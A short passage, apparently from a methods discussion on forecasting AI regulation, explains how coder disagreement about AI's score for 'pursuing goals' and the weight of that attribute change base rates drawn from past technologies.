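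This argument is strong when coders disagree about whether AI differs from past technologies. If two coders gave AI a 1 for pursuing goals and two gave it a 5, dropping the attribute would mean accepting the first pair's view, and a mean of 3 would match no coder's score. The argument is much weaker when the scores are 3, 3, 5 and 5, because the coders agree on the direction of the difference and its minimum size.

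Even if the coders agreed perfectly on AI's score for pursuing goals, that would not show how much weight the attribute deserves. All the past technologies have the same score on it, so their history can't show whether pursuing goals makes a regulator more or less likely. Adding the 3-point gap between AI and the past technologies to the state control example moves the base rate from 31% to 38% with AI's mean score, from 7% to 18% with coder A's score, and from 80% to 61% with coder D's. All three move towards the plain share of 40% because the extra gap makes every past technology almost equally distant from AI. The forecaster can show this effect by publishing the base rate and the distance to the nearest past technology both with and without the disputed attribute.
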